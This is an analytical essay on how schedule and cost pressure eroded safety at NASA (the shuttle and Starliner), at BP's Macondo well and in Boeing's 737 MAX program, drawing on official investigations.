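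After the Challenger accident in 1986, NASA moved control of the shuttle from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters so that rivalry between the centers would not keep problems hidden. In 1991, less than three years after shuttle flights resumed, NASA began cutting costs, partly because people thought it had overreacted to the Challenger report by adding too many layers of inspection. In 1996 the agency's head, Daniel Goldin, gave control back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle program at headquarters, objected that this restored the arrangement that had preceded Challenger, and resigned. The number of NASA staff working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 in 1993 to 12 in 2003.

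This looks more like reforms gradually weakening than a refusal to reform, as Rasmussen would have expected of any safety effort that people stop maintaining. It is also why the board wanted a technical authority independent of the program's budget and schedule.

O-ring damage became more common and more varied before Challenger, but the foam losses from the ramp showed no clear upward trend before Columbia. The main change was in how NASA classified them. The foam history is therefore a better example of a rule losing its meaning than of the process Vaughan describes, in which an organization accepts steadily larger departures from a rule.

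### Starliner

NASA has since had another narrow escape. On June 5, 2024, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off on the first crewed flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying crews to the station. Several thrusters failed as they approached, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its motion. They docked safely, but NASA decided not to risk bringing them home in it. They spent 286 days in orbit instead of the planned eight to ten, and returned in a SpaceX capsule.

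Ten thrusters failed on Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 and three on its second in 2022, according to *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026). In February 2026, NASA released an independent team's 311-page report on the crewed flight. The report listed technical problems that people had considered acceptable for flight without fully understanding them, according to Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). One staff member told the team, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

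NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to WLRN's *NASA chief blames Boeing, agency for failed Starliner astronaut mission* (2026). The NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* (June 2026) found that NASA had been overconfident in Boeing and had accepted its unrealistic schedules for launches and flight tests. Channel 24's *NASA назвала головну проблему Starliner* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the audit, adds that from May 2021 the program constantly worked as if launch were six months away, which harmed testing. A launch date that keeps moving can evidently harm testing too, because there never seems to be time for a test that takes a year.

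NASA also badly wanted a second way to reach the station in case SpaceX had to stop flying. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Isaacman as saying that advocacy for the program had "exceeded reasonable bounds". A backup capsule is itself a safety measure, but like Node 2, it had become something the program needed in order to succeed.

NASA took 21 months to classify Boeing's Starliner test flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In a letter quoted by EarthSky, Isaacman wrote that concern for Starliner's reputation had influenced the failure to declare a mishap. The inspector general instead blamed ambiguous reporting rules. Both could be right, since vague rules make it easier to avoid an unwelcome label. NASA had at first let the program investigate itself. *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A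 mishap'* (Wattles, 2026) reports that Isaacman called this inconsistent with the agency's safety culture.

Isaacman took office after these events and has flown twice in SpaceX's capsule, so he had little reason to defend the earlier decisions. But the investigators had finished their report before he arrived, and the inspector general also criticized the schedules. Isaacman said he was not equating the flight with Challenger or Columbia. An important difference is that when NASA had to choose how to bring the crew home, it chose the safer capsule despite a heated and unprofessional argument and the embarrassment to Boeing and itself.

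Starliner's next flight will carry no astronauts, and further safety redesigns have delayed its next crewed flight until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026). NASA plans to retire the International Space Station in 2030, which leaves Boeing about two years to carry crews there.

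## How separate time-saving decisions weakened the Macondo well

Most of the decisions that investigators later criticized at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico came in the last week or so before the blowout of April 20, 2010, whereas NASA took years to get used to burned O-rings and falling foam. Many of the Macondo decisions looked sensible to whoever made them. Together they left the rig depending on the cement at the bottom of the well, and nobody had good evidence that it had sealed.

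### Late and over budget

BP leased the Deepwater Horizon from Transocean for about $533,000 a day. It had planned to spend $96 million on the well. By the time of the blowout, it had spent more than $142 million and was at least 38 days behind schedule, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011). BP had asked its partners for more money three times, and Macondo ranked in the worst tenth of comparable wells for both cost and drilling speed. The rig was also 43 days late for its next job, according to a congressional committee quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*.

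Ten hours of rig time cost about $222,000, roughly half of one percent of the $46 million overrun. No single shortcut of that size could have brought the well back within budget, but people could see each saving the same day.

Three companies shared the work. BP's engineers in Houston designed the well, and two BP "well site leaders" directed operations on the rig. Transocean supplied the drilling crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement. Only a few of the 126 people on board worked for BP.

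### What holds a deep well closed

The oil and gas lay about 18,000 feet below the surface of the sea, in rock under very high pressure. Drillers hold back that pressure with the weight of mud, a heavy fluid that fills the well. They line the hole with steel tubes called casing. To seal the gap between the last tube and the rock, they pump cement down through the casing, out the bottom and up around the outside. If the mud and cement fail, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves on the seabed. A pipe called the riser connects it to the rig, about 5,000 feet above.

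The pressure of a column of fluid depends on its weight and height:

pressure (psi) = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × height (feet)

Drilling mud must press hard enough to keep gas out of the well without cracking the rock. At Macondo, the range of pressures that would do both was very narrow. On April 9 the rock cracked and mud drained into it. The crew plugged the cracks, but the engineers concluded they had "run out of drilling margin" and stopped drilling at 18,360 feet instead of the planned 20,200. John Guide, who led BP's team for the well, later said that losing more fluid into the rock had been "the No. 1 risk".

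BP's engineers then designed the cement job around that risk. They chose to pump the cement slowly and use only about 60 barrels, lightened with nitrogen bubbles. Before cementing, the crew circulated about 350 barrels of mud through the well, although a full cleaning would have taken 2,760. The engineers planned for the cement to reach 500 feet above the highest oil and gas, which met the federal minimum but not BP's own guideline of 1,000 feet. All these choices made the rock less likely to crack but a poor seal more likely. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found no sign that BP's engineers had formally analyzed the combined effect.

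The engineers had concentrated so hard on one danger that they paid too little attention to another. This, more than the wish to save time, led to these choices.

### Nine decisions

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk of a blowout and may have saved time. It judged that each had a less risky alternative.

| Decision | Less risky alternative | Did it save time? | Who decided |
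|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only six centralizers, which keep the casing in the middle of the hole | Wait for more of the preferred design | Yes | BP onshore |
| Pump the cement without waiting for the last stability test | Wait for the result, or redesign the cement | Yes | Halliburton, perhaps with BP, onshore |
| Skip the cement evaluation | Run it | Yes | BP onshore |
| Use leftover material as spacer, the fluid that separates mud from seawater | Use a properly tested spacer | Yes | BP onshore |
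| Remove the mud from the riser before setting a cement plug higher in the well | Set the plug first | Unclear | BP onshore |
| Set that plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, in seawater | Set it higher, or in mud | Unclear | BP onshore, with the regulator's approval |
| Add no other physical barrier | Install a mechanical plug | Yes | BP onshore |
| Accept a pressure test with unexplained readings | Keep investigating | Yes | BP, perhaps with Transocean, on the rig |
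| Bypass the tanks that measure returning fluid and do other jobs while removing the mud | Use the tanks and do the jobs separately | Yes | Transocean, perhaps with BP, on the rig |

The commission picked these decisions because they raised the risk and might have saved time, so the list cannot show that saving time usually made the well more dangerous. BP's engineers also made cautious choices, most clearly when they stopped drilling 1,840 feet short of the planned depth. But the list does show that most of the riskier choices were made in BP's offices rather than on the rig.

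BP required an outside team to review a well's design before drilling began, but it required no such review once drilling was under way, when one might have caught some of these decisions. BP's formal procedure for approving changes applied to the well's design but not to drilling procedures. The chief counsel's team found that almost every decision that may have contributed to the blowout was made after drilling began.

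### Six centralizers instead of 21

If casing leans against one side of the hole, cement flows up the wide side and leaves channels of mud on the narrow side, and gas can get through those channels. BP's original design called for at least 16 centralizers. On April 1 the team learned that its supplier had only six of the team's preferred type, which screws into the casing.

On April 15 Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran a computer simulation and told BP that six centralizers would not be enough to avoid channels in the cement. Guide was out of the office, so another team leader, Gregory Walz, got permission to fly 15 more to the rig. The new centralizers slid onto the outside of the casing, and an engineer on the rig reported that they had separate collars. BP's team distrusted that kind because parts could come loose and jam in the well.

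Guide objected that the extra centralizers would add 45 pieces that might come off, and wrote that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". BP left them out. Brett Cocales, a BP engineer, had doubts but wrote to a colleague, "who cares, it's done, end of story, [we] will probably be fine". He added that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck.

Guide's worry about loose parts was reasonable, although BP's investigators later concluded that the 15 centralizers had been the right kind. He also told investigators that leaving the hole open while they waited for better equipment would have carried risks. But nobody compared these risks systematically. BP didn't ask Halliburton for a new simulation or tell it that BP was using only six centralizers. A Halliburton engineer found that out by overhearing a conversation on the rig.

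The National Commission could not establish that the missing centralizers caused the blowout, so the episode is better evidence of how the team made decisions than of why the cement failed.

### Checking the cement

Halliburton had its own reasons to doubt the cement. If the nitrogen bubbles in foamed cement run together before it sets, the cement can harden full of holes. Two laboratory tests in February and one in April indicated that the mixture was unstable. Halliburton's staff then doubled the preparation time to three hours and began another test at about 2 a.m. on April 18. The test normally takes 48 hours, but the crew finished pumping the cement less than 47 hours after the test began. The result was arguably a pass, and Halliburton sent it to BP six days after the blowout.

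Halliburton says its staff performed the first April test improperly. BP had received one of the February results in an e-mail attachment, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company looked at it.

A team from another contractor, Schlumberger, was waiting on the rig to evaluate the cement. Its instruments send sound through the casing and measure the response, which changes when cement is bonded to the steel. BP sent the team home on the morning of April 20. Guide and his engineers had agreed beforehand to judge the cement job mainly by whether any fluid drained into the rock during pumping, and none did. This showed that they had avoided the problem they feared most, but not where the cement had gone or whether it was setting properly.

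BP had some grounds for skipping the cement evaluation. Many companies run it later, and it works better once the cement has fully hardened. It might also have missed the leak, because the instruments cannot examine cement inside the bottom section of the casing, and the chief counsel's team concluded that the oil and gas appeared to have come up through the casing. Even so, BP agreed in its own report that the team should have run the evaluation or found an equivalent check, given everything that had gone wrong with the well. By sending Schlumberger home, BP left one pressure test as the only direct check on the cement.

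### The order of the last steps

The Deepwater Horizon was too expensive to keep at a finished well. A smaller rig would come later to start production, so the crew had to close Macondo safely before leaving, a procedure called temporary abandonment.

BP's plan for temporarily closing the well changed repeatedly in eight days. The April 12 plan did not include a pressure test to check for leaks into the well. Two days later, BP added the test and scheduled the crew to set a cement plug before removing the mud from the riser. The final version, which the rig crew first saw on the morning of April 20, reversed that order. The crew would replace 3,300 feet of mud below the seabed with seawater, test the well, replace the mud in the riser, and only then set the plug.

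To save time, BP wanted the Deepwater Horizon to fit a lockdown sleeve, which locks the casing to the top of the well, because it could do the job faster than the later rig. BP planned to fit the sleeve last, to avoid damaging it, and to push it into place with the weight of 3,000 feet of pipe hanging underneath. The plug therefore had to sit well below the seabed to leave room for the pipe. BP also preferred to set plugs in seawater, so it would first have to remove the mud down to that depth.

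Replacing the mud at Macondo, which weighed about 14.0 pounds per gallon, with seawater, which weighed 8.6, down to 8,367 feet below the surface would reduce the pressure at the bottom of the well by about 2,350 psi. The mud had only just balanced the pressure of the oil and gas, so the cement would then have to hold them back. Merrick Kelley, who was in charge of BP's lockdown sleeves in the Gulf, said he had recommended using heavier pipe and setting the plug about 1,300 feet below the seabed. The shallower plug would have reduced the loss of pressure by roughly 560 psi.

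The commission was most troubled by BP's decision to remove the mud before setting the plug. During the removal, the blowout preventer would be open and the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier in the casing. The commission could not determine whether this order saved any time or why BP chose it. Production pressure may have contributed only by leaving too little time to think the plan through.

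On April 17, Guide wrote to his superior, David Sims, that the well site leaders were at their wits' end over last-minute changes and felt they were "flying by the seat of our pants". Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice, that they should stay positive, and that they had to accept some late changes. Sims later said he had taken the message as passing frustration, and Guide's other e-mails that day support that interpretation. The chief counsel's team saw no reason BP could not have stopped work until the planning caught up.

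### The pressure test

A negative-pressure test checks whether a well leaks inward. The crew lowers the pressure inside the well to what it will be once the drilling mud is removed, opens a pipe at the top to release the remaining pressure, then closes the pipe and watches. If the pressure stays at zero and nothing flows, the well is sealed. If the pressure returns, fluid is probably leaking in. Federal rules did not require this test, but BP had promised one in its permit application.

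The crew began at 5 p.m. on April 20. On the first attempt, they could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 266 psi, and when they closed the pipe it jumped to 1,262 psi. They found that spacer was leaking down past a rubber seal in the blowout preventer, and tightened the seal. On the second attempt, the pressure fell to zero but rose again to at least 773 psi. On the third, it rose to 1,400 psi.

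According to both BP well site leaders, Jason Anderson, an experienced Transocean supervisor, attributed the reading to a "bladder effect". By their account, he said that heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber seal, which passed the pressure to the drill pipe. Anderson died in the explosion and could not confirm or dispute this, and the two leaders had an interest in sharing the blame. Everyone who later testified or spoke to the chief counsel's team agreed that no such effect exists.

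Donald Vidrine, one of the well site leaders, insisted on another test using the kill line, a separate narrow pipe into the well. The crew watched it for 30 minutes and saw no flow, but the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi. Both pipes led to the same part of the well and should have shown the same pressure, so the difference was a warning. At 8 p.m. the men accepted the reassuring result from the kill line and declared the test a success.

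An earlier shortcut may have produced that reading by clogging the kill line. BP had mixed its spacer from two batches of leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. Once the mixture had passed through the well, BP could legally dump it in the sea instead of disposing of it onshore as hazardous waste. Nobody at BP or on the rig had used such a spacer before.

The National Commission thought the men had assumed the well could not be flowing and kept testing until they had convinced themselves. This reversed the burden of proof, much as on the night before Challenger's launch, because they should have treated the well as unsealed until the test showed otherwise. BP and Transocean had made the mistake easier by having no written procedure for the test and not training anyone to interpret it. Nobody onshore appears to have warned the well site leaders how difficult the cement job had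 been.

They also had no clear instruction to call shore about confusing results, and apparently did not call. Less than a week later Robert Kaluza, the other well site leader, described the bladder effect in an e-mail. Pat O'Bryan, the BP vice president in charge of drilling in the Gulf, had been visiting the rig during the test. When the e-mail reached him, he replied with several lines of question marks.

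Transocean had recently had a similar near miss. On December 23, 2009, a crew on one of its North Sea rigs was replacing mud with seawater when a barrier that had passed a pressure test failed. The crew closed the well in time, but Transocean lost 11.2 days of work and more than £5 million. The company then prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail", but there is no evidence that it reached anyone on the Deepwater Horizon.

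### How small increases in risk multiply

Suppose a well has four independent barriers, and each fails 1 time in 20. An accident requires all four to fail together, so its probability is (1/20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

Suppose someone's decision doubles the failure rate of one barrier, to 1 in 10. The chance of an accident rises to 1 in 80,000, which may still look acceptable to the person who made the decision. If three other people each do the same to a different barrier, the chance rises to (1/10)⁴, or 1 in 10,000. An accident is then 16 times as likely as it was originally, although each person saw the risk only double.

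The numbers are invented, but Macondo had four defences that fit the example fairly well: the cement, the pressure test, the crew's watch for gas entering the well, and the blowout preventer. Someone who skips a check on the cement naturally assumes that the other defences are as good as originally planned. But as Rasmussen had argued, the safety of a shortcut depends on what other people have already done.

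Multiplying probabilities in this way is valid only if the barriers fail independently, which they did not at Macondo. The crew thought the test had shown that the well was sealed, so they had less reason to suspect a leak during the next hour and a half. At about 9:01 p.m., pressure in the drill pipe began to rise when it should have been falling. It rose again by about 250 psi while the pumps were off for six minutes, and nobody seems to have noticed. By then the crew had several jobs under way, and the returning fluid soon bypassed the tanks whose levels would have shown that more was flowing out of the well than the crew was pumping in. Mud burst onto the rig floor between 9:40 and 9:43, and the first explosion came at about 9:49.

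The same people had to close the blowout preventer. By the time they tried, gas was already above it in the riser, and the flow may have been too strong for the valves they used. Tests after the accident also found low batteries in one of the preventer's two emergency control units and a defective valve in the other.

Bad cement and a misread test may make the crew more likely to miss the warning signs, and a late response may make the blowout preventer more likely to fail. If each of these two failure rates rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, the chance of an accident is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 400. That is 25 times the risk with independent barriers and 400 times the original risk.

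A test can damage the barrier it is meant to check. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that any foamed cement left inside the bottom of the casing would probably have been too weak to resist crushing when the crew lowered the pressure above it for the test.

### What BP counted

BP tracked the cost of about 10,000 items at Macondo, from a $15 cargo box to a day of the rig's time. Engineers planned the next well using the rig's database of the fastest time recorded for each task. Their target was the "technical limit", the time a well would take if everything worked perfectly. Against that target, a second plug or an extra test can easily look like wasted time.

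Pay and promotion depended partly on the same measures. Senior drilling staff could earn annual bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries above $200,000, based partly on performance reviews that counted days per 10,000 feet drilled and spending against budget. In 2009, Guide's supervisor praised him for championing an "every dollar counts culture", but also told him to bring safety up to the level of his drilling performance. The well's risk register, a list of things that might go wrong, covered only their effects on time and cost.

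BP put safety first on its review forms but measured it by injuries and safety meetings. These figures can help a manager track accidents such as falls on stairs, but they are almost no help in judging the chance of a blowout, because a well can become much more dangerous without anyone getting hurt. The chief counsel's team found that BP did not track how employees' decisions affected that risk.

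An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had already exposed the problem on March 23, 2005, when it killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP had set budget-cut targets of 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair. It also found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of control of major hazards. *Changing Business as Usual*, another chapter of the commission's report, reviews these findings and those of a panel led by former secretary of state James Baker. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had failed to distinguish personal safety from control of major hazards and had missed a chance to learn from three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

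BP had received this warning three years before Macondo and had acted on some of it. An independent expert found that its US refineries had met nearly all their planned milestones for 2009. But those reforms concerned refineries, and BP's reportedly excellent record in Gulf drilling may have made the same weakness harder to see offshore.

### Did anyone choose money over safety?

At a hearing in November 2010, the National Commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said his team had found no evidence that anyone had deliberately cut corners on safety to save money. Two months later, the commission wrote that, "whether purposeful or not," many of the decisions that raised the risk had clearly saved the companies time and money. It added in a footnote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it was cheaper. Bartlit's full report, in February 2011,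 called it "a reasonable inference" that the overruns had affected decisions, consciously or unconsciously, although almost everyone his team asked had denied it.

Others blamed cost more directly. The offshore regulator named BP's "cost or time saving decisions" among the causes, according to The Independent's *Regulator pins responsibility for Gulf spill on BP but blame shared*. The congressional committee quoted by Oil Change International wrote that BP appeared to have "repeatedly chose[n] risky procedures" to save money and time. In 2014 a federal court ruled that BP had been grossly negligent, meaning that its conduct fell far below reasonable care. The ruling does not by itself establish that anyone knowingly traded safety for money.

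The oil industry disagreed. In KUNC's *Panel spreads blame for BP oil rig explosion* (2011), Jack Gerard, the president of the American Petroleum Institute, called the accident an exception and pointed out that companies had drilled more than 42,000 wells in the Gulf. That record shows that offshore drilling doesn't usually end in disaster, but an average over 65 years, which includes many easier wells, is a poor measure of the risk at a deepwater well whose engineers had already run out of margin.

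The e-mails about the centralizers are the best evidence for amoral calculation. Guide listed the ten hours among his objections, so he did weigh time, and Cocales thought Guide was right about "the risk/reward equation". But the loss Cocales had in mind was a repair to the cement. He did not mention an explosion and seems to have left it out of his calculation.

Accepting the pressure test is much harder to explain as a gamble to save money, because the men who accepted it were on the rig. If they had believed that gas was entering the well, they would have been risking their own lives to save BP a few days. Oberon Houston, a former BP engineer who had worked on one of its North Sea platforms, told the commission that the company pursued cost control with a ferocity he found terrifying. He also said that nobody there was ever asked to take a risk, "but it often ends up like that."

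## How schedule and training promises shaped the Boeing 737 MAX

Early in the 737 MAX program, Boeing promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing held to this for about eight years, including the months after the first of two fatal crashes. During that time, its staff rejected or downplayed safety features that might have led the regulator to require more training.

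The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, often in a prosecutorial tone. They drew on Boeing's own e-mails and interviews with its managers, and this evidence is more reliable than the language they used to describe it.

### A rival's new engines

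In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. A month later James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. He thought Boeing would probably bring out a completely new small airliner toward the end of the decade.

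American Airlines changed that plan. It had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than ten years. In the spring of 2011, the New York Times later reported, its chief executive called Boeing's to say he was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. In July, American ordered 260 Airbus aircraft, half of them A320neos. It also committed to buying 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a model Boeing did not launch until August.

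Lack of money does not fully explain why Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new airliner. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated in 2011 that a new airliner would cost about $10 billion to develop, compared with $3 billion for new engines on the 737, and Boeing was reportedly losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 it built. But from 2013 to 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, enough to develop four new airliners by Aboulafia's estimate. A new design would also have taken longer, and airlines could have kept ordering from Airbus in the meantime.

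The 737 was awkward to modify because it sat low to the ground. Boeing had designed it that way in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The previous version's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, compared with at least 28 on the 787. To fit larger engines, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wings and lengthened the nose gear by about 8 inches. The new engine position made the aircraft less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added the MCAS software to compensate.

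### A promise about training

When pilots move between versions of an aircraft, the FAA sets their extra training at one of five levels, from A to E. Level A may require only reading printed material. Level B adds computer courses, but no simulator training. Michael Teal, the MAX program's chief engineer, told the committee that Level B was a "design objective", which Boeing took to mean no more than 16 hours of computer training. Boeing was treating the FAA's decision as part of the aircraft's specification.

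In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first US customer, that required Boeing to take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so the penalty could have reached $391 million. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the discount would have cut that profit by roughly 7 or 8 percent.

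Customers besides Southwest also stood to lose from a simulator training requirement. In February 2015, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, warned that it would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines because there were too few simulators.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning that assumption. In August 2016, the FAA provisionally approved Level B training, which does not require a simulator, and estimated that the course would take about two hours. Boeing had already been advertising simulator-free training for two years, which gave it one more reason to resist a stricter requirement.

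Forkner defended the promise vigorously. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would confront any regulator who tried to require simulator training. That year he also talked an airline out of training its pilots in a simulator, and he later boasted to a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$". A federal jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. His messages show that he knew how much money depended on the training level, but not that he thought the aircraft was dangerous.

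### One sensor and four seconds

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down during an ordinary climb, and could do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

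Boeing first wanted MCAS to counter the nose pitching up at high speed, which was the subject of a November 2012 design memo. In March 2016, Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the program's general manager, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer farther at low speed. Boeing needed the change to meet FAA requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall, when the wings lose lift. The redesign also made MCAS more powerful in the minutes after takeoff, when pilots have little height to recover.

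According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. Teal said he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the program's engineers, none of whom reported to him.

Because the system used only one sensor, the pilots were the main barrier between a false reading and a crash. In a November 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, instead of the assumed four, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. Teal said he had not known about it either.

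One pilot's simulator test cannot show how long the average airline crew would take to respond. But this pilot was a test pilot and probably knew that the test concerned MCAS. Most airline pilots had never heard of the system, and there is no good reason to think they would have responded faster. The result should at least have led Boeing to test more pilots.

Other employees noticed the weaknesses too. In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This was close to what later happened in both crashes. He had described the danger without classifying it as a safety issue, much as NASA had treated falling foam as a maintenance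 issue.

### Two Lion Air flights

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. It gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely in Jakarta.

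This near miss gives some support to Boeing's assumption about pilots, since the crew did stop MCAS with switches already in the cockpit. But they had help from someone who was not busy flying the aircraft. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the switches had worked, which was the most useful thing he had learned.

A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people.

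Boeing had to design the MAX for bad sensors and ordinary crews, although some people blamed the airlines for the crashes. Poor maintenance may explain how a bad sensor got onto the Lion Air aircraft. The European Union had banned Lion Air from 2007 to 2016, and investigators rejected its mechanic's photographs of the sensor repair because they showed another aircraft. The first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on 737s, but the other three pilots on the two flights had each flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours.

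### Features that threatened the promise

In June 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, because presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed, and the committee found no sign that he told the agency.

On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove all references to the system from the pilots' flight manual. The FAA officials who granted the request did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

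Boeing also did without several other features, or put them off:

| Feature | What it offers pilots | What Boeing did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern crew-alerting system | Displays faults and helps them decide which to deal with first | Obtained an exception from the FAA | Impractical and expensive |
| Synthetic airspeed | Calculates the speed by computer as a check on the measured speed | Rejected it after an engineer raised it in 2013 | Cost, and the risk that pilots would need a simulator |
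| Alert for disagreeing angle sensors | Warns that one sensor may be wrong | Found in 2017 that it did not work on most aircraft and planned to fix it in 2020 | To combine the repair with another software release |

The rejection of synthetic airspeed, a system Boeing already used on the 787, shows the effect of the training promise most clearly. Managers turned it down partly because it might require the training that Boeing had promised to avoid. Because of that promise, a change to what pilots saw could count against a feature, however much the feature improved safety.

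None of the three features would have prevented MCAS from activating. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. A computed airspeed might have helped them judge which readings to trust, and a better alerting system might have sorted the alarms.

In 2012, Boeing also considered a warning light that would show when MCAS failed to activate, but did not install it. The light would not have helped with an unwanted activation. Mica Endsley, an expert on how people work with machines, told the committee that pilots needed a display showing each time MCAS engaged and what it was doing.

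Boeing had certified the disagreement alert as a standard feature, but a software fault made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did nothing on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing blamed its software supplier, though Boeing had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the fault. It found the fault in August 2017 and drafted a notice to airlines, but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

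Convenience seems to explain this delay better than the training promise does. Boeing wanted to repair the alert when it introduced a larger model, the MAX 10. In September 2026 the MAX 10 was still awaiting certification, according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9* (2026), though the crashes must account for much of the MAX 10's delay. The FAA said its safety regulations did not require the alert, but once the alert was part of the approved design, Boeing had to make it work on every aircraft.

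### Keeping the promise after a crash

Boeing's first advice to pilots after the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people, did not name MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on November 10, 2018, after they had asked about it. In January 2019 it told the FAA that adding MCAS did not affect flight safety or what pilots needed to know, and recommended Level A training on it, a lower level than Boeing had obtained for the aircraft in 2016.

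On March 1, 2019, the FAA warned that Boeing's changes to the software might require more than Level A pilot training. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed nine days later. In January 2020, Boeing finally recommended simulator training for MAX pilots. It also planned to connect MCAS to both sensors and stop it from activating repeatedly. That December, Congress passed a law reforming aircraft certification.

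By early 2020, Boeing estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest contractual penalty it could have owed Southwest.

### Schedule pressure during development

Managers of the MAX program kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. Leverkuhn told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the clock was an "excitement generator" and that it reminded people of the schedule. He said the program talked about "the value of a day" while still expecting people to be thorough.

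Cuts to the testing budget are better evidence than a clock on a wall, because they could remove checks directly. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for flight tests and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. These totals cannot show whether the lost work would have exposed the flaw in MCAS. But Boeing's staff raised the main weaknesses anyway, so a lack of testing was probably not the biggest problem.

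After the aircraft's first flight in 2016, Boeing also gave Teal restricted stock to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Such bonuses are not unusual, but he received his before any airline had flown the aircraft.

Several current and former employees told the committee that these habits went back to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which finance gradually displaced engineering. Harry Stonecipher, an executive who came to Boeing through the merger, said in 2004 that he had meant to make it run "like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The two crashes may have affected the employees' memories, but Stonecipher said this 14 years before the first one.

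### A request to stop the line at Renton

The factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built the MAX, was under pressure separate from that on the designers. On June 9, 2018, as Boeing was raising output from 47 aircraft a month to 52, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor there, wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. Pierson thought schedule pressure was damaging quality, and he described an exhausted workforce. He later testified about heavy overtime and jobs that workers had to do out of order because parts arrived late.

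Out-of-sequence work is risky because workers may have to reopen a finished part of the aircraft and then put everything back. Pierson, a retired naval officer who had commanded a squadron, said that for the first time he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane.
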